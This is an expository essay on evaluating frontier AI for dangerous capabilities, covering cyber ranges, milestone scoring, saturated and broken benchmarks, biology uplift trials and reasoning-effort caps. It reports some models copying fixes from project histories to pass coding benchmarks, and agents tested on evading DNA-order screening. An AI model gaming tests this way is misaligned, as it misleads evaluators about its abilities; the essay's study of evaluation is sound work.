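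Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also require very different levels of expertise. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, points out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as other people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, yet far fewer people can do it. Rein replies that METR wants to factor expertise out, since models already have a great deal of it and still fail at long, ordinary jobs. That is reasonable for measuring autonomy, but for misuse it could hide the danger, because a task that takes a virologist ten minutes may be impossible for everyone else.

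Step counts can even rank tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. AISI tests cyberattacks on two simulated networks. One takes 32 steps, and the other, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts but the seven-step one in three of ten.

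Since no measure of difficulty is reliable on its own, an evaluator should record several for each task and look into any conflicts. If people finish a task in ten minutes and every model fails it, the models may have a real weakness, or the task may be broken.

### Many small cyber tasks or one long attack

AISI's narrow suite consists of self-contained problems, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks in their study of inference compute. With this many separate results, one odd task has a limited effect on the total. A failure usually points to a particular missing skill.

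A real intrusion requires an attacker to combine such skills across many machines. AISI therefore built a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which someone can carry out a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small corporate network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours.

Models can pass small tasks and still fail to combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's own multi-stage test, reports that models that do well at writing code or analysing networks commonly fail when they have to sequence tasks or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. The evidence seems to support the opposite conclusion, because scores from tests that hide these failures should overstate what a model could do in an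 operation.

A range is effectively one task, however many steps it contains, and AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons because it has only two. They are also easier than many real networks. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. It plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends active defenders, and suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation.

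### Partial credit by milestones

When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. On a pass-or-fail test, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first machine. AISI instead counts the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

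A simple calculation shows why partial credit gives earlier warning. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps, and its attempt ends at the first step it fails:

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

With ten attempts, a model in the first row would probably never finish, but the average number of steps it completed would still rise as it improved towards the second row.

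Steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes 16 steps isn't half as capable as one that completes 32. It may have met an obstacle at step 17 that it could never pass. An obstacle also prevents evaluators from measuring how well the model would do on later steps. Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Evaluators can test the later steps by starting additional runs past the obstacle and reporting them separately from runs that started at the beginning.

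A simple count also works only if there is one route through the network. A model that finds a shortcut past five milestones shouldn't lose credit for them. Irregular's benchmark uses *attack trees*, which show what each step depends on and so allow for branching routes. *Introducing SOLVE+* extends Irregular's difficulty scoring from single tasks to whole operations, which can take an expert weeks or months.

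### Making more tasks without starting again

The easiest way to enlarge a suite is to vary existing tasks. HCAST grouped related tasks into families. In one family, the tasks are to produce crosswords of different sizes, starting with a three-by-three grid. A model that can do one variant can often do the others, so variants add less information than new problems. Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of $n$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 25 counts as much as 5 unrelated tasks instead of 25.

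Every run also needs a fresh copy of the environment. Evaluators usually package it in *containers*, bundles of software that start in the same state each time. Without a reset, one model can benefit from another's work. RAND saw a model use the progress a different model had already made on a target, so its run took less time and money.

Shared software such as Inspect lets evaluators run tasks from many authors with the same tools and logs, but moving a suite to it can change the scores. When METR moved to Inspect from its own system, Vivaria, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them better. METR needed this comparison to establish that the differences were small enough to go ahead with the move.

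Models can now build some of the tasks themselves. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that turns environments with a single vulnerability into ranges where the attacker has to use each compromised machine to reach the next. Some agents design an attack path and fit compatible vulnerabilities into it, and others then carry out the complete attack to check that it works. The system produced 1,148 working ranges from 287 distinct attack chains. Since each chain was used for about four ranges on average, the number of distinct problems is closer to 287. Tests on these ranges showed a large gap between models' ability to break into the first machine and their ability to move on to others.

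An agent can't confirm that a range is solvable if it can't solve it. Giving the agent the intended route lets it check harder ranges, and a human specialist can check the hardest ones. METR had people complete each of its tasks at least once, including tasks for which it had no properly timed attempt.

### What another hard task costs

Running a model on a long task may cost less than timing people on it. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost \$8,000 or more, because METR pays programmers at least \$50 an hour. Three successful baselines for that task would cost \$24,000, or \$48,000 if half of the attempts failed after the same amount of work. Ten of the 50-million-token model attempts priced earlier would cost \$2,800.

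Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. The successful part of that work alone comes to 480 hours, nearly a fifth of all the human time that went into METR's 2025 suite.

### Saturation

A task suite is *saturated* when models solve nearly all of it and their scores are too close together to distinguish them. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, became saturated at around 90%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much higher.

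As METR's suite saturates, its estimates become more uncertain, because models fail too few tasks for METR to set an upper limit. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

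The same thing happened to AISI's narrow cyber suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted a deliberately low token budget. AISI could make the suite harder for a while by restricting tokens, but that doesn't show the models' real limits.

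Tasks added to a suite may also be harder or easier than their ratings suggest. After METR enlarged its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. An evaluator who changes the suite should rerun at least a few old models on it, because otherwise a change in the tasks can look like progress.

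### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Pro is a set of software tasks taken from real projects. The model has to add a feature or fix a bug, and hidden tests check its code. Frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

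An automatic filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis, a sensible precaution because a confident explanation from a model can easily sway a reviewer.

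The faults distort scores in both directions. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour, so correct or reasonable solutions failed. Other tests checked too little and passed incomplete work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's total of 34.1% is closer to this than it looks, because it includes tasks whose main fault its engineers judged to be inadequate tests, which make a task too easy rather than unsolvable. Those tasks make up 9.4% of the benchmark, and excluding them lowers OpenAI's total to about 25%. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults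 elsewhere.

Broken tasks distort results most among the hardest tasks in a suite. If six of the 20 hardest tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 70% on them, and a reader may take the missing 30% as evidence of safety. If 2% of all the tasks are impossible, no model can score 99%, so the suite can't be used to demonstrate 99% reliability. Checking only the failures isn't enough, because it removes tasks that are unfairly hard but leaves in those that are unfairly easy.

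Leaked answers have also spoiled task suites. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated" (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had withdrawn that recommendation. The analysis company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

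The coding company Cursor tried to measure this kind of copying. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog that reports the result second-hand, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. If those figures are right, the model could solve most of the tasks it had copied answers for, so a copied answer doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

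Writing new tasks and keeping them private protects against leaks into training data, and METR withholds most of its tasks for this reason. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answer, but it can make a cyber test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Evaluators can leave more of the internet available if the task is private and uses a newly made vulnerability.

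### Dividing effort between today's frontier and more severe dangers

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more tasks near the current frontier and tasks that would show much more serious dangers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, $y$. A test suite's sensitivity, $r(y)$, is high where its tests are good at detecting dangers of severity $y$. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects.

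If a model's true level is $y_t$ and it has passed a threshold $y^*$, the probability that the suite reveals this is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Only tests with difficulty between the threshold and the model's true level help detect that the model has passed the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the model is at 11, the chance of detection is 63% with a sensitivity of 1 throughout that range, but under 10% with a sensitivity of 0.1. At the lower sensitivity, a model would have to reach almost 17 before the evaluator had an even chance of detecting that it had passed 10.

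If evaluators test only near the frontier, their estimate of danger stops rising once models pass the hardest test, even as the danger grows. Evaluators who test only for extreme dangers see scores of zero and can't tell how fast models are approaching those dangers. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should balance the two kinds of test. Tests near the frontier track steady progress, and tests for more severe dangers limit how late evaluators notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

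The model gives no universal ratio, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. Its single scale can't represent a system that is excellent at finding vulnerabilities but poor at moving through a network. It also assumes that a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, but a leaked answer can let it pass. The basic argument doesn't depend on these details, because a suite can't detect a danger it has no test for.

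Evaluators also need to spend money on different things for the two kinds of test. At \$50 an hour, \$100,000 buys 250 eight-hour baselines but only twelve that last 160 hours. Near the frontier, accurate times are worth paying for because they determine the estimate. They matter less for a severe test. If a model takes over a realistic, defended network, it makes little difference whether a specialist would have needed 100 hours or 200. The evaluator can use an estimated time and spend the money on having specialists confirm that the attack is possible and that success would represent a real danger. Milestones can show whether models are getting closer while the rate of complete success is still zero.

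## Testing biology and chemistry, where answers are hard to check

A program can check whether a model has solved some cyber tasks by comparing two strings. Biology and chemistry tasks can rarely be checked this easily. If a model writes a plan for producing a virus, someone has to carry it out in a laboratory to learn whether it works. That can take weeks, and evaluators can't do it with a real weapons agent. Anthropic acknowledges in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it could not directly assess whether the model's biological designs would work, because it could not test them in a laboratory.

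Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as questions with known answers, expert reviews of a written plan, or laboratory work with a harmless organism. They also have to keep more of their material secret, since a good set of questions and answers about making pathogens could help someone make them. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of tracking pathogens through their genetic data, publishes only example tasks and restricts access to the full set. This secrecy means fewer outsiders can look for flawed questions.

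### Questions with known answers

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of about 1,270 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which a program grades by counting correct answers. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The questions measure background knowledge that a weapons project might draw on, not the ability to run one. Li and colleagues also meant the set for testing "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a model, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses it for that. Anthropic did not include WMDP in its chemical and biological assessments of Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1.

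The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is harder. It covers troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the test has 322 questions, some of which require interpreting an image. Anthropic uses a multiple-choice version on which human experts averaged 22.1%, and considers any score at or above that notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

VCT scores from different reports may not be comparable. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test but uses only the 107 that need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on those. The report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Each expert who took that test answered only a subset matched to their expertise, so the human and model scores don't cover the same questions.

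Even if a model beats virologists in a fair comparison, that is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help, because the test-writers have already described each problem in an expert's vocabulary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask next and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

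### Written plans and rubrics

A written plan is closer to what an attacker needs. To grade one, experts usually write a *rubric*, a list of points a good answer should contain, and a person or program awards marks for each. Anthropic has two long-form virology tasks graded this way, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two other firms. An agent has to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, from beginning to end, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable.

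Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, lower than the older Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were typically shorter than Opus 4.7's and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards. Anthropic did not regard the drop as a real loss of capability.

Rubric scores can make comparisons between effort settings misleading, because Claude models write terser replies at lower effort and can lose points for leaving out details they could have supplied. Suppose ten of a rubric's 50 points are for routine steps that an expert would take for granted. An answer that omits those steps can't score above 0.80, even if the rest is perfect. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking for the same level of detail in every run.

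### Biology tasks for agents

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, and a program can grade it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three kinds of task: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting designs past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. Every agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented protocols were enough, and less well on a task that required new reasoning about biological data.

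A program can check a DNA design against rules, but it can't tell whether the design would work in a cell. Anthropic has met this problem with SecureBio's own test of screening evasion, shown in the last column below with the scores from its other automated tests of known weapons:

| Model (2026) | VCT, old version | VCT, updated | Long-form task 1 | Long-form task 2 | Screening evasion, out of 10 pathogens |
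|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 7 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | – | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1 |

It is hard to believe that Opus 5 is really several times better at this than the two Mythos models. Anthropic writes in its September card for Mythos 5.1 that the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus, and says it intends to drop the test. The definition of "high concern" on this test also changed, from evading every screening method for one pathogen in the June card to doing so for all ten in the September card.

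Evaluators can get a better answer key from unpublished laboratory results. Dyno Therapeutics supplied Anthropic with two tasks based on such results. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of those people, and its design score was above the 75th. In the other task, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The virus is harmless and used in gene therapy.

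OpenAI has taken the same approach with Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. Grading is quick because the laboratory work is already done, but few such results are available.

Time limits need care in these tests. BioSecBench-Surveillance leaves refusals out of the pass rate but counts timeouts as incorrect, on the grounds that experts using the right methods finish well within the limit. Counting timeouts this way makes sense if the model works at least as fast as the experts, but at a high effort setting, a model could be on the right path and still run out of time, which would be a censored failure.

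### Few results by effort setting

Developers have published very little on how effort settings affect biology or chemistry scores. The clearest example is a protein-design project, rather than a benchmark, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour, \$10,000 project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran the project once at max effort and once at high effort, and failed both times. One run produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other produced nothing.

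Anthropic does not state which effort setting gave which result, and one run per setting is too few to separate the effect of effort from chance. It attributes both failures to the model getting stuck checking its own work. If that is right, more reasoning won't necessarily help.

Anthropic also updated its version of the VCT to support effort settings on newer models, but did not publish results for each setting. After the update, Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Mythos 5 to four points behind, as the table shows. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful, which implies that gaps of three or four points between models aren't meaningful either.

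In the basic RNA task, each model could use a million tokens and two hours of tool calls. In a second version, it had two million tokens, 24 hours and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version, but the token limit, time limit and reports had all changed, so the result doesn't show what the extra compute contributed.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, argues that the million-token limit may have limited the model's performance. It prices a million tokens at \$50 and an equivalent scientist at \$150 to \$250 an hour. Two to three hours of human work would therefore cost \$300 to \$750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though the review estimates the gap at 2 to 10 times. It asks Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with compute. That seems reasonable,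 although more compute may not help on every test (scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, stay roughly flat).

### Trials with people

All the tests so far measure the model alone. A *human uplift trial* measures what people can do with a model that similar people can't do without it.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use the internet only. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had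 produced them.

The models, which ran without safety classifiers, included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) did so, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

Nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance.

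After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true multiplier was between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). If 20% of unaided novices would complete some task, the estimate for novices with AI is 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and more than a doubling of the success rate.

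The trial also measured what novices got out of the models after four hours of training, which may be much less than the models could provide. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The upper end of the interval isn't a safe limit for a determined attacker with more practice, who might do better.

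It is even less of a limit for later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the AI models had often given incorrect advice. In their comparison, a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones. So some participants may have failed because of errors that newer models no longer make. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether better advice would lead to more completed work.

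The alternative explanation is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the skill acquired only through laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only foundational skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the unaided novices managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. But over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence.

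Trials on a computer show much larger effects. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. On tasks like these, a novice can gain a lot by passing on the model's answer, which isn't possible when the task is to keep cells alive.

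### Judging a threshold when the tests are saturated

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind.

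Anthropic treats Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the CB-1 capability and applies the corresponding safeguards. It no longer tries to prove that its strongest models lack this capability, and it writes that it is hard to be fully confident either way. The automated tests have little influence on this decision, because Anthropic would classify a model as strong as Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

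CB-2 is harder to judge, because Anthropic still claims its models are below the threshold. It described the decision on Mythos 5 as "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team, which suggests that the model made up for their missing expertise.

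With six teams, this could easily be luck. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take both top places one time in five, and they could still do so occasionally if specialists had a modest advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

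Anthropic nevertheless concluded that neither model crosses CB-2, mainly because they rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because they accepted a user's flawed plan instead of challenging it. In a separate trial of Mythos 5, five teams developed scenarios for a biological attack, and all of their plans had critical gaps.

These reasons are sensible, but they come from a handful of people. In September, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Overall, there is less evidence for chemistry than for biology. Anthropic's automated tests for these models all cover biology, and it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming (expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model) for Opus 5.

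Anthropic also used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards for the expert sessions, and suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the final one. Some of the weaknesses it counted as evidence against CB-2 may therefore be partly due to using the earlier version, which Anthropic says modestly lowers its confidence. It also says that better prompting and scaffolding reduce some of the weaknesses, but not the lack of new ideas.

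The decision on Opus 5 rests on less evidence. Its automated scores were similar to those of Mythos 5 or slightly better, and Anthropic ran no human trials because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier. Anthropic relied partly on the failed protein-design runs to argue that Opus 5 was weaker. Two failures by an early version are weak evidence of a capability limit, particularly when the apparent cause is excessive checking, which a better prompt might correct.

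*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, argues that the CB-2 assessment has moved from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic had also made the threshold harder to reach. The earlier wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. A model could make an expert team much more likely to succeed and still fall below the new threshold, as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably does for well-resourced teams.

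The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but calls for more experts and an independent assessment. Its case is strong because automated tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, so a high score doesn't establish that a model has crossed CB-2, and recent models score too high to rule it out. The decision therefore depends on expert judgement that outsiders can't check. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by restricting access to advanced biology on both Mythos models, even though it concluded that neither had crossed the threshold.

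## Choosing the reasoning-effort setting

Once the tasks are ready, the evaluator has to decide how much the model should reason in each call. A capability test should show the model at its best, and on hard tasks that often means using the highest setting. But longer reasoning can hit a cap before the model answers, and on some tasks it makes the answers worse. Anthropic thought Opus 5 had failed at protein design because it got stuck checking its own work.

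### Ways to control reasoning

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to a problem after 3,000 reasoning tokens, checks it for another 2,000 and then replies. An evaluator can use several methods to find out how the model would do with only 4,000 reasoning tokens, and these methods can give different results even on this one problem.

An evaluator can use a lower *named effort setting* to request less reasoning from the start. The model might then skip checking its answer and still be right, or take a shortcut and get the problem wrong. Because developers train models to follow these settings, the result shows how the model performs in actual use, but the evaluator has to get the token count from the log afterwards.

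A *hard cap* stops the reasoning at 4,000 tokens, even if it is unfinished. The model in the example never replies, so the grader marks the problem wrong. A hard cap measures whether the model can finish within the limit, which the model can't plan for unless it has been told about it.

Evaluators can also run the model once with no effective limit and apply the caps to the recorded responses later. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* by marking every response longer than the cap as wrong. This method gives the same result as a hard cap but needs only one run, so chance differences between runs can't affect the comparison.

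*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also started from one long reasoning trace per problem, but cut it at each budget from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and had the model answer from what it had written so far. In the example, the model would now get the problem right, because it already had the answer at token 3,000. This method measures how soon the model finds an answer, even if it would have gone on checking that answer. It requires the complete reasoning trace, which most closed models don't show, so the study used five open-weight models.

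*Budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, can make reasoning longer or shorter. As Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, when the reasoning reaches a set limit, the software inserts a marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:". If the model tries to stop before the limit, the software leaves out the marker and adds "Wait" so that the model continues. An evaluator could use this method to extend the example model's reasoning to 8,000 tokens and see whether it keeps its correct answer or changes it to a wrong one.

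For a closed model, a named setting with a high cap comes closest to what an attacker could do, since outsiders can't insert text into the hidden reasoning. For an open-weight model, an attacker could also use budget forcing, so the evaluator should try it.

### One large gain, then a plateau

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) measured how much reasoning helps on multiple-choice tests in subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics. They defined each effort level as a cap on reasoning tokens (1,024 for low and 8,192 for medium) and allowed another 4,096 tokens for the reply.

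Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy far more than extending it did. Accuracy was 61.2% with reasoning off, 73.4% at low effort and 73.9% at medium. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less. It scored 68.1% both with reasoning off and at low effort, where it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question, and 70.2% at medium. Across the four models compared, the eightfold increase from low to medium added between 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points.

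Prompting is a poor substitute for the reasoning-effort setting. Instructions such as "think step by step" raised accuracy by about four to five points on eight models running without a reasoning budget. No prompting technique did better than asking the question directly on four models that were already reasoning.

The plateau occurred because the models stopped reasoning long before they reached the cap, so raising it wouldn't change much. At medium, they used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, which is 7 to 20% of the cap. Preet and colleagues therefore showed that a larger allowance adds little on these questions. To test whether more reasoning also adds little, they would have needed to make the models think for longer.

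They also found that requesting no reasoning doesn't always turn it off. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using 1,369 tokens on average when it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. They therefore excluded both models from their estimate of the gain from turning reasoning on. If they hadn't checked the token counts, they would have reported a 16.9-point gain for GPT-5, even though it had also reasoned on some of the baseline questions.

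### What happens when the cap matters

On harder problems, the size of the cap can matter more than the choice of model. Zeng and colleagues ran six models on 1,288 mathematics problems, from routine exam questions to olympiad level, with a limit of 256,000 tokens that had practically no effect. They then applied smaller caps to the records. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Average tokens used, no effective cap | 2K cap | 8K cap | 32K cap | No effective cap |
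|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 18,099 | 7.8 | 38.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 31.1 | 73.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Hunyuan 3 | 12,384 | 35.7 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 27.7 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12,125 | 10.6 | 49.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 13,907 | 40.9 | 63.2 | 80.2 | 87.3 |

Raising the token cap from 2,000 to 8,000 added at least 22 points to every model's score. At a cap of 1,000, scores ranged from 0.1% to 25.8%, and no model solved any problem from AIME, the hardest of the four sets.

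These results are consistent with *ReasonLab* because the multiple-choice questions needed few tokens, so the models rarely came near the cap, whereas many of the mathematics problems needed far more than the smaller caps allowed. Within the mathematics sets, harder problems also needed larger caps. With 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next solved 69.2% of the MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME problems. With 32,000 tokens, it solved 97.8% of the MATH-500 problems and 83.3% of the AIME problems. An evaluator who piloted only on easy problems could conclude that a small cap was enough, and then record zero on the harder tasks that matter most.

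A cap can also lower a model's score when the model's average token use is well below it. Gemini 3 Flash used 4,844 tokens on average, yet the 8,000-token cap lowered its score from 91.4% to 73.8%, because the problems that needed long reasoning exceeded the limit. To judge whether a cap is safe, the evaluator therefore needs to know how many calls reached it, as well as the average.

Marking long responses wrong is a harsh test, because a model told it had 2,000 tokens might have reasoned more briefly, though telling it may not help much. When Zeng and colleagues also instructed Gemini 3 Flash to think for at most 2,048 tokens, it scored 35.1%, only four points above the result in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4% with the same instruction. When they raised its limit to 8,000 tokens, it scored 88.0%, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%, although it used only about 1,000 more tokens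 per problem on average.

### Rankings that change with the cap

Qwen 3.6 Plus ranks first in the table without an effective token cap but last at 8,000 tokens. Step 3.5 Flash goes from last without an effective cap to first at 2,000 tokens. Anyone who wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an old one could therefore do so by choosing the right cap, and could show the opposite with a different one.

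In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (August 2026), Guedes de Souza and Panisson studied such reversals by testing four open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) on school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model answered 2,017 questions under seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and answers cut off by the cap counted as wrong.

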